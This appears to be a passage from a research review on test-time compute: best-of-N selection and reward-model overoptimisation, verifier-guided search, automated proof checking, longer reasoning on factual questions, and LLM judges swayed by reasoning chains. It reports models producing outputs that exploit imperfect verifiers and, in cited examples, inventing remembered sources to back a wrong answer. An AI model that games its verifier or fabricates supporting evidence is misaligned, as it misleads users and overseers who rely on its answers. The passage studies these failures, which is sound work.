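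They also observed the rise and fall in experiments, but used the score of a second, larger reward model as the "true" reward. Yu, Wu and Block measured whether the answers were correct. With their main reward model, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. Accuracy followed the same pattern with two newer reward models.

### Softer selection and caution

One remedy is to follow the verifier's scores less strictly. Soft best-of-N, which Khalaf and colleagues study, works as follows:

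1. The model writes *n* candidates, and the verifier scores each one.
2. The program gives each candidate a weight of *e* raised to the power λ times its score, where λ is a setting.
3. It picks one candidate at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights.

At λ = 0, every candidate has the same chance of being selected, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-N. For example, if three candidates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and λ is 5, their chances are about 57%, 35% and 8%, so an overrated candidate with the top score isn't always selected.

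Choosing λ requires grading a sample of answers by the true standard. The best value is reached when the verifier's score no longer correlates with the true reward among the answers that the method picks. Raising λ improves the result up to that point and worsens it afterwards. In a simulation by Khalaf and colleagues, the verifier misranked only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, yet soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once *n* reached about 50.

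Soft selection reduces the influence of all high scores in the same way. **Caution**, a two-stage method from Yu, Wu and Block, instead lowers the scores of candidates that look unfamiliar. They reason that a reward model is fairly accurate on typical responses but less so on the unusual ones that turn up when N is large.

Before use, the model answers a set of training questions, and nobody needs to grade these answers. For each answer, a program records the list of numbers that one of the reward model's inner layers produces. A second, smaller network then learns to predict that list from the answer. Its predictions become accurate for typical answers, but it has not been trained on unusual ones.

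When the system has to choose among new candidates, it computes

adjusted score = verifier's score − λ × prediction error,

and returns the candidate with the highest result. The wrong laundry solution dropped from first to 996th out of 1,000 under this rule.

The table gives accuracy at the best N and, after the slash, at N = 512. The predictor learned only from GSM8K questions, so the other two benchmarks test whether it works on unfamiliar material.

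| Benchmark | Verifier alone | Verifier with caution | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 82.6% / 81.1% | 81.3% / 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 13.6% / 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 18.5% / 11.0% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the verifier's score and choosing the most typical response worked best.

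Part of this improvement may come from more answers being in the required format. An accuracy of 1.7% is far below what guessing would score on BIG-Bench Hard, where many questions offer only a few options, so the grader probably found no answer in the required format in many of the selected responses. The laundry solution also lacked the final line the instructions asked for, and Yu, Wu and Block say that the penalty favours responses that follow the format. Counting the selected responses that contained a readable answer would show how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

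Caution probably can't catch errors that a model makes often. If a model misreads the triangle problem in the same way in most of its samples, the chain that ends in 27.9 is a typical response. The predictor will have been trained on many like it, so the penalty will be small, while a correct but unusual solution could receive a large one. Caution should therefore work better against strange outputs that exploit the verifier than against common coherent errors.

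### Discarding every good path in a tree search

In a tree search, the verifier scores partial chains, so wrongly rejecting one also discards everything that would have followed from it. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which a model writes complete chains without a verifier intervening. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and two kinds of verifier. One estimated the chance of reaching the right answer from a partial chain, and the other was a process reward model.

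On GSM8K, search with the process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one complete chain. By 16 chains it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On the harder MATH problems, search with the other verifier lost its lead at four chains and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

These figures measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished chain is right, not the accuracy of a single selected answer. Giving a user one answer requires a further selection step, and repeated sampling leaves many more wrong chains to reject at that step. If the same weak verifier made the selection, it might also miss the right chain in this larger, more varied pool. So the study shows that the search loses right answers that plain sampling would have found, but not which method would give a user more right answers.

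The comparison also favored the beam search because Yu, Li and Wang matched the methods by the number of finished chains, although the beam search generated eight candidates for every partial chain it kept. The beam search fell behind despite generating much more text.

They traced most failures to the verifier. With the verifier that estimated success, 77% to 89% of failed searches failed at a stage where the model had written at least one valid partial chain but the verifier kept none. A partial chain counted as valid if at least one of its trial continuations (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the right answer. This test accepts some chains that contain errors, because a continuation can repair a mistake or reach the right number by luck.

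The search fell further behind on harder problems. With the same verifier, DeepSeekMath's search at 32 chains trailed by 3.1 points on the easiest level of MATH problems and by 23.9 on the hardest. When the models were trained without any problems from the hardest level, it trailed by 32.8. With many samples, the search was therefore least useful on the hardest problems, where extra computation is most attractive.

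The verifiers were small and started from the same models that wrote the solutions, so they may have shared some of those models' weaknesses. A stronger verifier should discard fewer good paths and keep search ahead of plain sampling for longer. But plain sampling never discards a finished chain, so its coverage keeps improving with more samples on problems the model has some chance of solving. Search can therefore still fall behind if its verifier sometimes rejects every good path at an early step.

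### Screening 700 open problems

Mathematical proof shows what happens when a verifier works at scale without a reference answer. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's database of Erdős problems listed as open in December 2025. Google DeepMind built the agent on Gemini Deep Think and included a verifier that judged proofs in ordinary language. It passed 212 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded them and reached a definite verdict on 200:

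| Verdict | Responses | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the accepted responses, 31.5% were technically correct, which happens to be almost the same share as in the worked example above. This share isn't enough to calculate the verifier's error rates, because Feng and colleagues did not report grades for the 488 problems whose responses the verifier held back. If none of those responses was correct, the system had no valid proof for 625 problems and ended with an accepted wrong proof on 137 of them, or 22%. That rate is a lower limit, because it would be higher if any of the held-back responses were correct.

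The 50 responses in the middle row resemble the triangle chain that reached 27.9. Each argument was valid but relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, and this reading often made the problem trivial. In most cases, the agent chose the wrong accepted meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions from Bloom's site. In others, the agent answered the question as written, but the website or Erdős's own text contained a mistake. If a response is coherent when its argument is valid and correct when it answers the intended question, 50 of the 63 valid responses were coherent but incorrect. Feng and colleagues did not grade an unselected group for comparison, so we can't tell from these figures whether the verifier made such errors more common.

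A formal proof checker would have rejected the 137 flawed arguments but not the 50, because it cannot test whether a statement captures the intended problem. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also stresses this limit.

The human grades are also somewhat uncertain. Most of the graders in the first round were not specialists in the relevant areas, and they worked quickly to narrow the pool to 27 candidates for the experts. Careful graders could disagree too. Five mathematicians read the agent's original solution to problem 1051, which appealed to "standard comparison theorems" at an important step. Four accepted this and one did not, and discussion did not settle the disagreement.

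The figure of 13 out of 700 is also not the rate at which the agent solves open problems, because nine of the 13 already had solutions in the literature. For five of those nine, the agent had only found the existing solution. The other four solutions appeared to be new, but Feng and colleagues judged that none was substantial enough for a research paper on its own. They spent more effort searching the literature and establishing what the problems meant than checking the proofs.

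### What better verifiers gain

A system can also use its verifier to choose among many proofs of one problem. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) combines two ways of doing this with generative verifiers, which are language models that write out an assessment before giving a verdict. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote 256 proofs and compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament until 16 remained. It then judged each of the 16 separately 32 times, and the program returned the proof with the highest average score.

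On problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which was at the limit of the model's ability, the method returned a correct proof half of the time, whereas the simpler baseline never did. This is a real gain, but it was measured on only one problem, which the model could sometimes solve. Increasing the number of judgements per proof helped only up to about 32.

The results were much less encouraging on problems 5 and 6 of the same competition. Mahdavi and colleagues collected 48 proofs that GPT-OSS had produced with various selection methods, all with critical errors, and asked the stronger GPT-5 to grade them. It accepted seven, a false acceptance rate of 15%. It still accepted some of the wrong proofs when it was given a reference solution or when the grade was the majority of five judgements. At a rate of 15%, if the judgements were independent, there would be a 98% chance that at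 least one proof in a batch of 24 wrong ones would pass. The sample covered only two problems, so the rate on other hard problems could be quite different.

A stricter verifier accepts fewer wrong proofs but also rejects more correct ones. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a Qwen3 model with several prompts on a set of 204 graded proofs. With the most lenient prompt, the model accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With the strictest, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct. These figures imply that the model accepted about one seventh as many wrong proofs with the strictest prompt as with the most lenient.

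Training the Qwen3 model on human grades had a similar effect under a third prompt, raising the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 23% to 54%. Mahdavi and colleagues then applied the judge to solutions of problems with a numerical answer, half of them right and half wrong. Training barely changed the share of accepted solutions that had the right answer, from 60% to 63%, but it cut the share of right solutions that the judge accepted from 67% to 17%. They suggest that the judge had mainly learned to notice faults of style, such as missing justifications. Such a judge would accept wrong proofs that look complete, so this is the closest these experiments come to supporting the inference about coherence. But solutions written to obtain a number may leave out steps that a proof needs, so the judge may also have been right to reject some of them as proofs.

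A verifier can score well on a set of graded proofs without checking their reasoning. On test proofs from *The Open Proof Corpus*, a rule that looked only for the word "triangle" in the problem and a row of three dashes in the proof correctly judged whether the proof was valid 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often failed at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs, used the dashes to separate sections.

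More recent work has lowered false acceptance by changing the judge's task. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, start from the cost of human checking. The number of accepted candidates that an expert must read for each right one is the inverse of the acceptance formula, or

1 + (1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa*).

In the example at the start of this section, it is about 3.1. Correct solutions to hard problems are rare and valuable, so Nie and colleagues limit the share of them that the verifier may reject, for instance to 5%, and then try to reject as many wrong solutions as possible.

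OSVerify separates finding a possible error from deciding whether it matters. One model call looks for errors in the whole solution, then in each half, then in smaller parts. For each proposed error, a second call receives the problem, the full solution and that single objection, and classifies the objection as unfounded, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system repeats this check several times and rejects the solution if any objection is classified as serious often enough. Judging a specific objection seems to be easier than judging a whole solution. With GPT-OSS-120B on research-level problems, the AUROC was 0.90 for specific objections and 0.68 for whole solutions.

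The table shows the share of wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B, acting as the verifier, accepts when it may reject at most 5% of right ones. The figures in brackets show how many accepted solutions an expert would have to read for each right one if 5% of all candidates were right and the verifier rejected the full 5% of right ones.

| Method | Putnam100 (competition) | FirstProof-Eval (research level) |
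|---|---|---|
| Vote among repeated judgements | 61.6% (13.3) | 64.1% (13.8) |
| OSVerify | 29.6% (6.9) | 42.0% (9.4) |
| OSVerify with trained second stage | 10.4% (3.1) | 37.7% (8.5) |

Adding more judgements to the simple vote stopped helping after a point, so the improvement came from asking a different question. The best version still accepted more than a third of the wrong solutions to research-level problems. Nie and colleagues used weaker models to imitate problems beyond a verifier's ability, so current models would probably do better on these benchmarks.

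The 5% limit also applies to the test solutions themselves, because the experiments don't address how to set the threshold beforehand. A threshold that rejects 5% of right solutions on one set of problems may reject more on another. The choice of limit can also greatly affect how many wrong solutions are rejected. When Nie and colleagues required the verifier to keep every right solution on Putnam100, the untrained version could not reject any wrong ones, but the trained version still rejected 86% of them.

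## What longer reasoning does to factual questions

In mathematics, a model can often derive what it does not remember and then check the result. It can do neither for a question like who appears in the "21 Guns" video, which it can answer only from memory. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested whether longer chains of reasoning help with factual questions in a closed-book setting, where models have no search engine or other outside source.

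### Fourteen models and three benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and 824 from FRAMES. SimpleQA questions ask for single facts, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. FACTS Parametric questions resemble what people type into search engines ("highest hockey stadium in india"). FRAMES questions require combining facts, as in "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?"

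The method for lengthening the reasoning depended on what each of the 14 models allowed. OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a budget of thinking tokens. The open Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models were given the "Wait" cue up to 12 times.

Most models received a prompt to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer more than 80% of the questions with this instruction, so they received a prompt without it. GPT-4o-mini graded every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and its grades differed from human ones in only 2 of 300 sampled cases.

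Longer reasoning rarely improved accuracy. At high effort, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as at low effort, with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, gained 3 to 5 percentage points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort. The two Gemini 2.5 models improved by over 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the smaller budget had often cut off their reasoning.

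False answers, which Zhao and colleagues call hallucinations, often became more common. The share of all SimpleQA questions answered falsely rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, over 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. Changes this large on 800 questions are unlikely to be due to chance. The share fell for two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and over 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

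### Willingness to answer

Zhao and colleagues compared each model's responses to the same question at two levels of reasoning. Of the SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b answered falsely only at the higher level, it had declined 95.0% at the lower level. On the other two benchmarks, the figure was over 85%. The models that improved did so mostly by declining more questions. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini stopped answering falsely, it declined 93.1% and answered the rest correctly. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declined 88.8%.

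These percentages partly reflect how hard the questions are. If a model gets 5% of the questions right at low effort and declines 60%, declined questions make up 92% of those without a false answer. Most new false answers would then come from declined questions even if extra effort affected declined and correctly answered questions equally. The totals are better evidence because every response is right, wrong or declined. If wrong answers rise by 25 points while accuracy barely changes, the share of questions declined must fall by about 25 points.

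Voting over up to 15 chains, by contrast, made false answers rarer for all five models that Zhao and colleagues tested. The rate fell by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, again mainly because the models declined to answer more often. "I don't know" can win such a vote if the wrong guesses differ from one another.

### Invented support for an early guess

Longer reasoning may also make a model more confident in a wrong guess. One SimpleQA question is when John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a Fellow of AAAI, the main American society for artificial intelligence research. The reference answer is 1993.

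At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain and declined to answer. At high effort, it started with 2008 and 2004, then suggested "maybe in 2005". It wrote that his CV might list the fellowship under 2005, and later that it remembered reading the 2005 list on the AAAI website. It also supplied the wording of his entry, including his university and country. It repeatedly wrote that it had to be sure, but each time it checked the year against its claimed memory of the same list. Its final answer was 2005.

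The chain also falsely states that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001, which makes 2005 plausible and rules out the right answer, 1993. The last part of the chain reads as a well-supported argument, which may make the answer more convincing, but the model that guessed the answer also generated all the support for it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly when Zhao and colleagues asked how much Jeffrey Epstein's bond was in July 2006. With 256 thinking tokens, its reasoning stopped before it reached a figure, and it declined to answer. With 512, the published summary of its reasoning describes a "mental simulation" of a search in which CNN, *The New York Times* and court summaries all gave $2 million. The reference answer is $3,000. In this case, the larger budget let the model finish its reasoning but also let it invent supporting evidence.

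Zhao and colleagues measured how far into a chain the false final answer first appeared. On SimpleQA, this was on average 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. The false answers also recurred more often in the longer chains, frequently alongside invented details. Zhao and colleagues describe this as consistent with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

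The share of the chain that followed the first appearance of the false answer clearly rose, from 54% at low effort to 83% at high effort. But the model, gpt-oss-20b, did not necessarily settle on its answer sooner, because its high-effort chains were over eight times as long on average. The false answer first appeared 17.2% of the way through the chain at high effort and 45.7% at low effort. In a chain eight times as long, the 17.2% point is about three times as many tokens from the start as the 45.7% point in the shorter chain.

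This evidence is observational, so it can't show that the early guess or the invented details caused the final answer. The model might have been likely to answer 2005 from the start and produced the details as a by-product. The two groups also contain different questions, because at high effort the model answered many that it had declined at low effort. Right answers may also appear early and recur as often as wrong ones. An experiment could insert the same wrong guess near the start of some chains and a neutral sentence in others, then let the model continue and compare how often it ends with that guess.

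### Why thinking cannot supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why accuracy might stop improving. They consider **arbitrary facts**, which nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as a stranger's birthday. In their definition, every candidate answer is equally likely beforehand, and knowing one answer doesn't help with any other question.

A trained model's parameters stay fixed while it answers, so what it writes depends only on them, the question and random sampling. If training left no information in the parameters about the year of Mylopoulos's fellowship, thinking for longer or voting over a thousand reasoning chains will not make the model's guess better than chance.

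In mathematical terms, for a given question,

*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*),

where *A* is the true answer, *R* is the final response and *M* is the trained model. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. With *m* equally likely candidates, the chance of error is at least

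1 − (*I*(*A*; *M*) + log 2) / log *m*.

A birthday has 365 possible answers, so *m* is 365. If the model has no information about the birthday, the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%. A blind guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time, so the formula's minimum can be well below the actual error rate.

The argument implies that accuracy cannot exceed what the information in the parameters allows, but a model may not already use everything it knows. Nobody has measured that limit for these models. Zhao and colleagues' comparison shows that the first few hundred tokens of reasoning can recover a great deal of information. With almost no reasoning, GPT-5 got 20.1% of SimpleQA questions right and 24.5% wrong. At low effort, using 477 reasoning tokens on average, it got 41.4% right and 14.9% wrong. On FRAMES, its accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. By contrast, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on SimpleQA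 stayed below 4%, perhaps because it had never learned most of the answers. The theory is compatible with the experimental finding that accuracy stops rising after a modest amount of reasoning, but it doesn't predict where this will happen.

The limit also doesn't apply to facts that a model can deduce from other facts. One FRAMES question is who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning stopped after working out that she would have been born in 1958, and it answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, and it correctly answered Harold Wilson.

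Search tools also remove the limit by bringing in new information. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a set that requires finding obscure documents. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the rate of false answers by over 10 percentage points.

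The theory limits how many questions a model can answer correctly, but it does not determine how often the model declines to answer. If a model can get at most 20% of a set of questions right, answering half of the set means getting at least 30% of it wrong, and answering 80% means getting at least 60% wrong. The model could instead use the extra reasoning to identify questions it can't answer correctly. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b identified the AAAI question as one of these.

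### Whether newer models show the pattern

Zhao and colleagues published their first version in September 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models it tested. *AA-Omniscience*, by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives results for later models at several reasoning settings on 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, whereas Zhao and colleagues report wrong answers as a share of all questions. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of responses that were not correct gives the share of all questions answered wrongly.

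The table applies this conversion to the results of March 2026. Each cell gives the lower reasoning setting first.

| Model and settings | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, medium / high | 22.2% / 24.0% | 33.0% / 41.1% | 44.8% / 34.9% | 42.4% / 54.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low / high | 14.2% / 15.5% | 74.3% / 79.5% | 11.5% / 5.0% | 86.6% / 94.1% |
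| GPT-5.2, medium / xhigh | 37.7% / 43.8% | 37.7% / 44.8% | 24.6% / 11.4% | 60.6% / 79.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, low / high | 47.1% / 55.9% | 44.9% / 40.1% | 8.0% / 4.0% | 84.9% / 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, off / max | 45.2% / 46.4% | 41.7% / 32.9% | 13.2% / 20.7% | 76.0% / 61.3% |

The three OpenAI models followed the earlier pattern: they declined to answer less often and gave more wrong answers. GPT-5.2 also gained 6 points of accuracy, so the longer reasoning recovered some knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained nearly 9 points of accuracy and gave fewer wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave fewer wrong answers mainly because it declined more often. However, its comparison is between reasoning switched off and on, and switching reasoning on had also reduced false answers for several models in the earlier study.

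The effect can reverse within one model. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 mini answered 72.3% of the questions wrong. The share fell to 33.0% at medium effort and rose to 41.1% at high effort. Zhao and colleagues' SimpleQA results follow the same pattern, with 82.4% wrong at minimal effort, 40.6% at low effort, and over 15 points more than that at high effort. A little reasoning apparently helped this model notice what it didn't know, and further reasoning undid part of that benefit.

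*HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark study that tested short questions about obscure and invented facts, likewise found that the effect of reasoning on how often a model declines to answer depends on the model. Training probably explains much of the difference, and high effort evidently doesn't force a model to guess. *Jais 3* (2026), the developers' report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives results with high-effort reasoning on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. When the six Jais models could not answer correctly, they mostly declined, whereas two of the three leading models used for comparison nearly always guessed. At maximum effort, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy was 4 points higher.

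Newer models still mostly gain little accuracy from more reasoning, at least near the top of their effort range. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported 56% accuracy for GPT-5.5 at high effort and 57% at xhigh. The September edition of its *AA-Omniscience* lists 66% for Claude Fable 5.1 at xhigh and 67% at max. GPT-6 Astra's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh, a difference that chance could easily produce. So longer reasoning does not make every model give more false answers.

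### Reporting results at each reasoning budget

Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting right, wrong and declined answers together. Evaluators should do this separately for each reasoning budget, because any single figure can hide an important change. In the table, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gives fewer wrong answers with more reasoning, but its hallucination rate rises because it declines a smaller share of the questions it doesn't get right.

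Combined scores also hide changes in their components. Many studies of SimpleQA use an F-score, defined as 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*), where *c*, *i* and *n* are the numbers of correct, incorrect and declined answers. GPT-5's F-score stayed at around 52% as its reasoning grew tenfold, even though its incorrect answers rose by 9 percentage points. In this formula, two or three more correct answers per hundred questions offset nine more incorrect ones.

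The net score penalises guessing more heavily. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it, giving one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining. Models that behave very differently can still get similar scores. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder edition, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong and declined most of the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 with 68% right, which implies about 22% wrong. A user who can check answers easily might prefer Claude Fable 5.1 despite its lower score.

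Users who know the shares of right, wrong and declined answers can choose a reasoning budget according to how much harm a wrong answer does. Moving GPT-5.2 from medium to xhigh adds 6.1 percentage points of right answers and 7.1 points of wrong ones. If declining is neutral and the extra computation is ignored, the longer reasoning is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does less than about 0.86 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For GPT-5 mini, the threshold for moving from medium to high is about 0.2.

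Some developers already publish how often a model is correct, wrong or unsure. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 60.1% of a set of difficult questions correctly without tools and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. The same breakdown at each reasoning setting would show whether extra thinking improved the model's answers or only made it answer more often.

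The instructions and questions should stay the same across budgets, because they can affect how often a model declines to answer more than the reasoning does. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of people, places and other entities, gpt-oss-20b declined 55.9% of the questions, compared with at most 11.5% in the *AA-Omniscience* results above. Evaluators should also publish how each question's result changed between budgets. Totals alone can't show whether a model began declining questions it had answered wrongly, or corrected those answers and began declining questions it had answered correctly.

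## When coherent but wrong reasoning persuades automated judges

Evaluators often use a language model to judge whether an answer is right, and they can show it the answer alone or with its chain of reasoning. The reasoning may help, because a visible mistake suggests that the answer is wrong. But it may also persuade the judge to accept a wrong answer it would otherwise have rejected. In best-of-N, where the judge is the verifier, the user may then see that wrong answer.

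### Measuring persuasion

The evaluator needs a set of answers already known to be right or wrong. The judge assesses each answer twice, in separate conversations, once with the reasoning and once without. Everything else stays the same, so apart from random variation any change in the verdicts comes from the reasoning. Four quantities describe the judge in each condition:

- *H* is the share of right answers that it accepts.
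- *F* is the same share for wrong answers, or its false acceptance rate.
- Discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).
- The criterion is *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. These formulas come from signal detection theory, which treats the judge as if it scored how convincing each answer is and accepted those above a cutoff. Discrimination is the distance between the average scores of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. At zero, the judge can't tell them apart. The criterion is how far the cutoff lies above or below the midpoint between the two averages. It is negative when the judge accepts answers readily and positive when the judge is strict. The theory assumes that both sets of scores follow normal curves with the same spread, which yes-or-no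 verdicts alone can't confirm.

For example, a judge with *d′* = 1 and *c* = 0 accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones. If reasoning only makes the judge more lenient, lowering *c* to −0.5, the judge accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If reasoning instead halves *d′* to 0.5, making the judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and leaves *c* at 0, the figures are 60% and 40%. False acceptance rises in both cases, but an instruction to be stricter could restore the original performance only in the first.

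### A worked example with factual questions

Tu and colleagues tested ten judges on 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and the reasoning, including the chain about "21 Guns". Another model compared the answers with reference answers and marked 116 (23.2%) right and 384 wrong. The judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure that an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, with no explanation, so a rejection may mean that the judge was unsure rather than that it thought the answer was wrong.

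The published results include "overconfidence", the number of wrong answers accepted as a share of all 500 answers. Dividing it by 76.8%, the share of answers that were wrong, gives the false acceptance rate. For Qwen3-8B as judge, the rate is 38.2 / 76.8 = 50% without the reasoning and 65.8 / 76.8 = 86% with it. Similarly, dividing "conservativeness" by 23.2% gives the share of right answers that the judge rejected. The table gives rates calculated this way for five of the judges. Tu and colleagues did not report *d′* or *c*.

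| Judge (without / with reasoning) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% / 96% | 50% / 86% | 1.02 / 0.65 | −0.5 / −1.4 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 75% / 85% | 19% / 57% | 1.54 / 0.87 | 0.1 / −0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 89% / 83% | 30% / 29% | 1.73 / 1.51 | −0.4 / −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% / 75% | 45% / 23% | 1.49 / 1.40 | −0.6 / 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% / 56% | 29% / 8% | 1.88 / 1.59 | −0.4 / 0.6 |

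The reasoning made Qwen3-8B much more lenient. Only 25% of the answers it accepted with the reasoning were right, down from 34% when it saw the answers alone. That is barely better than accepting answers at random, since 23.2% of all answers were right. GLM-4-Z1-32B shows most clearly how reasoning can make a judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It was the most accurate judge when it saw the answers alone, but the reasoning tripled its false acceptance rate. A judge that does well on answers alone may therefore be easy to persuade.

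Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter. Its false acceptance rate fell from 29% to 8%, but the share of right answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%. Its discrimination, meaning its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, fell from about 1.9 to 1.6. This fall could be due to chance, because with so few right answers the standard error of the difference is about 0.2, treating the two sets of verdicts as independent. There is no sign that the reasoning improved this judge's discrimination.

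Even so, its overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, because being stricter improves accuracy when most answers are wrong. If half of the answers had been right, the same acceptance rates would have lowered its accuracy from 81% to 74%.

Reasoning can still help a judge find an error. Asked when Toyota first came to the United States, a model answered 1958, but its reasoning mentioned that some sources might give 1957, the reference answer. According to Tu and colleagues, strong judges used the reasoning to identify the error.

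The results were much worse when DeepSeek-V3.1, which got 46.4% of the questions right, wrote the answers and the reasoning. Showing the reasoning to the six judges tested on these answers raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from between 12% and 34% to between 63% and 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest acceptance rate in both conditions, but its discrimination fell from about 2.6 to 0.4. Its caution towards Qwen3-8B's reasoning evidently didn't extend to reasoning written by a stronger model.

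Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's chains look more plausible and better structured, but they did not score the chains for coherence. Errors in the reference answers could explain part of the rise, since good reasoning should convince a judge to accept a correct answer that was marked wrong. One could measure how much they explain by rechecking the answers marked wrong that judges accepted only when they saw the reasoning.

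### Disturbing fluency and factuality separately

Tu and colleagues also edited the chains to find out which features of the chains affected the judges. They used another sample of Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, 44.8% of which were right. To disturb fluency without adding errors, they inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. To disturb factuality as well, they made one or more of these statements false, for instance by changing 365 days to 100.

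The table shows the share of all answers that four judges accepted when the statements came at the start of the chain.

| Judge | Answer only | Original reasoning | Four true statements added | One of the four made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

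For Qwen3-8B, four irrelevant sentences cancelled the entire rise in acceptance that the reasoning had produced. The same sentences had less effect at the end of the chain, where the model still accepted 86.0% of the answers. Making one statement false had little further effect. Adding more false statements had no consistent effect, although the published texts may be mislabelled, because the version called "wrong 3" contains four false statements and "wrong all" contains three.

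These acceptance rates combine right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether the edits helped the judges tell right answers from wrong ones. But many of the extra rejections were mistaken. GPT-4o accepted only 18.4% of the answers after the first edit, although 44.8% were right, so it rejected at least 59% of the right ones. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected at least 98% of the right answers. The irrelevant text apparently made the judges distrust the whole response.

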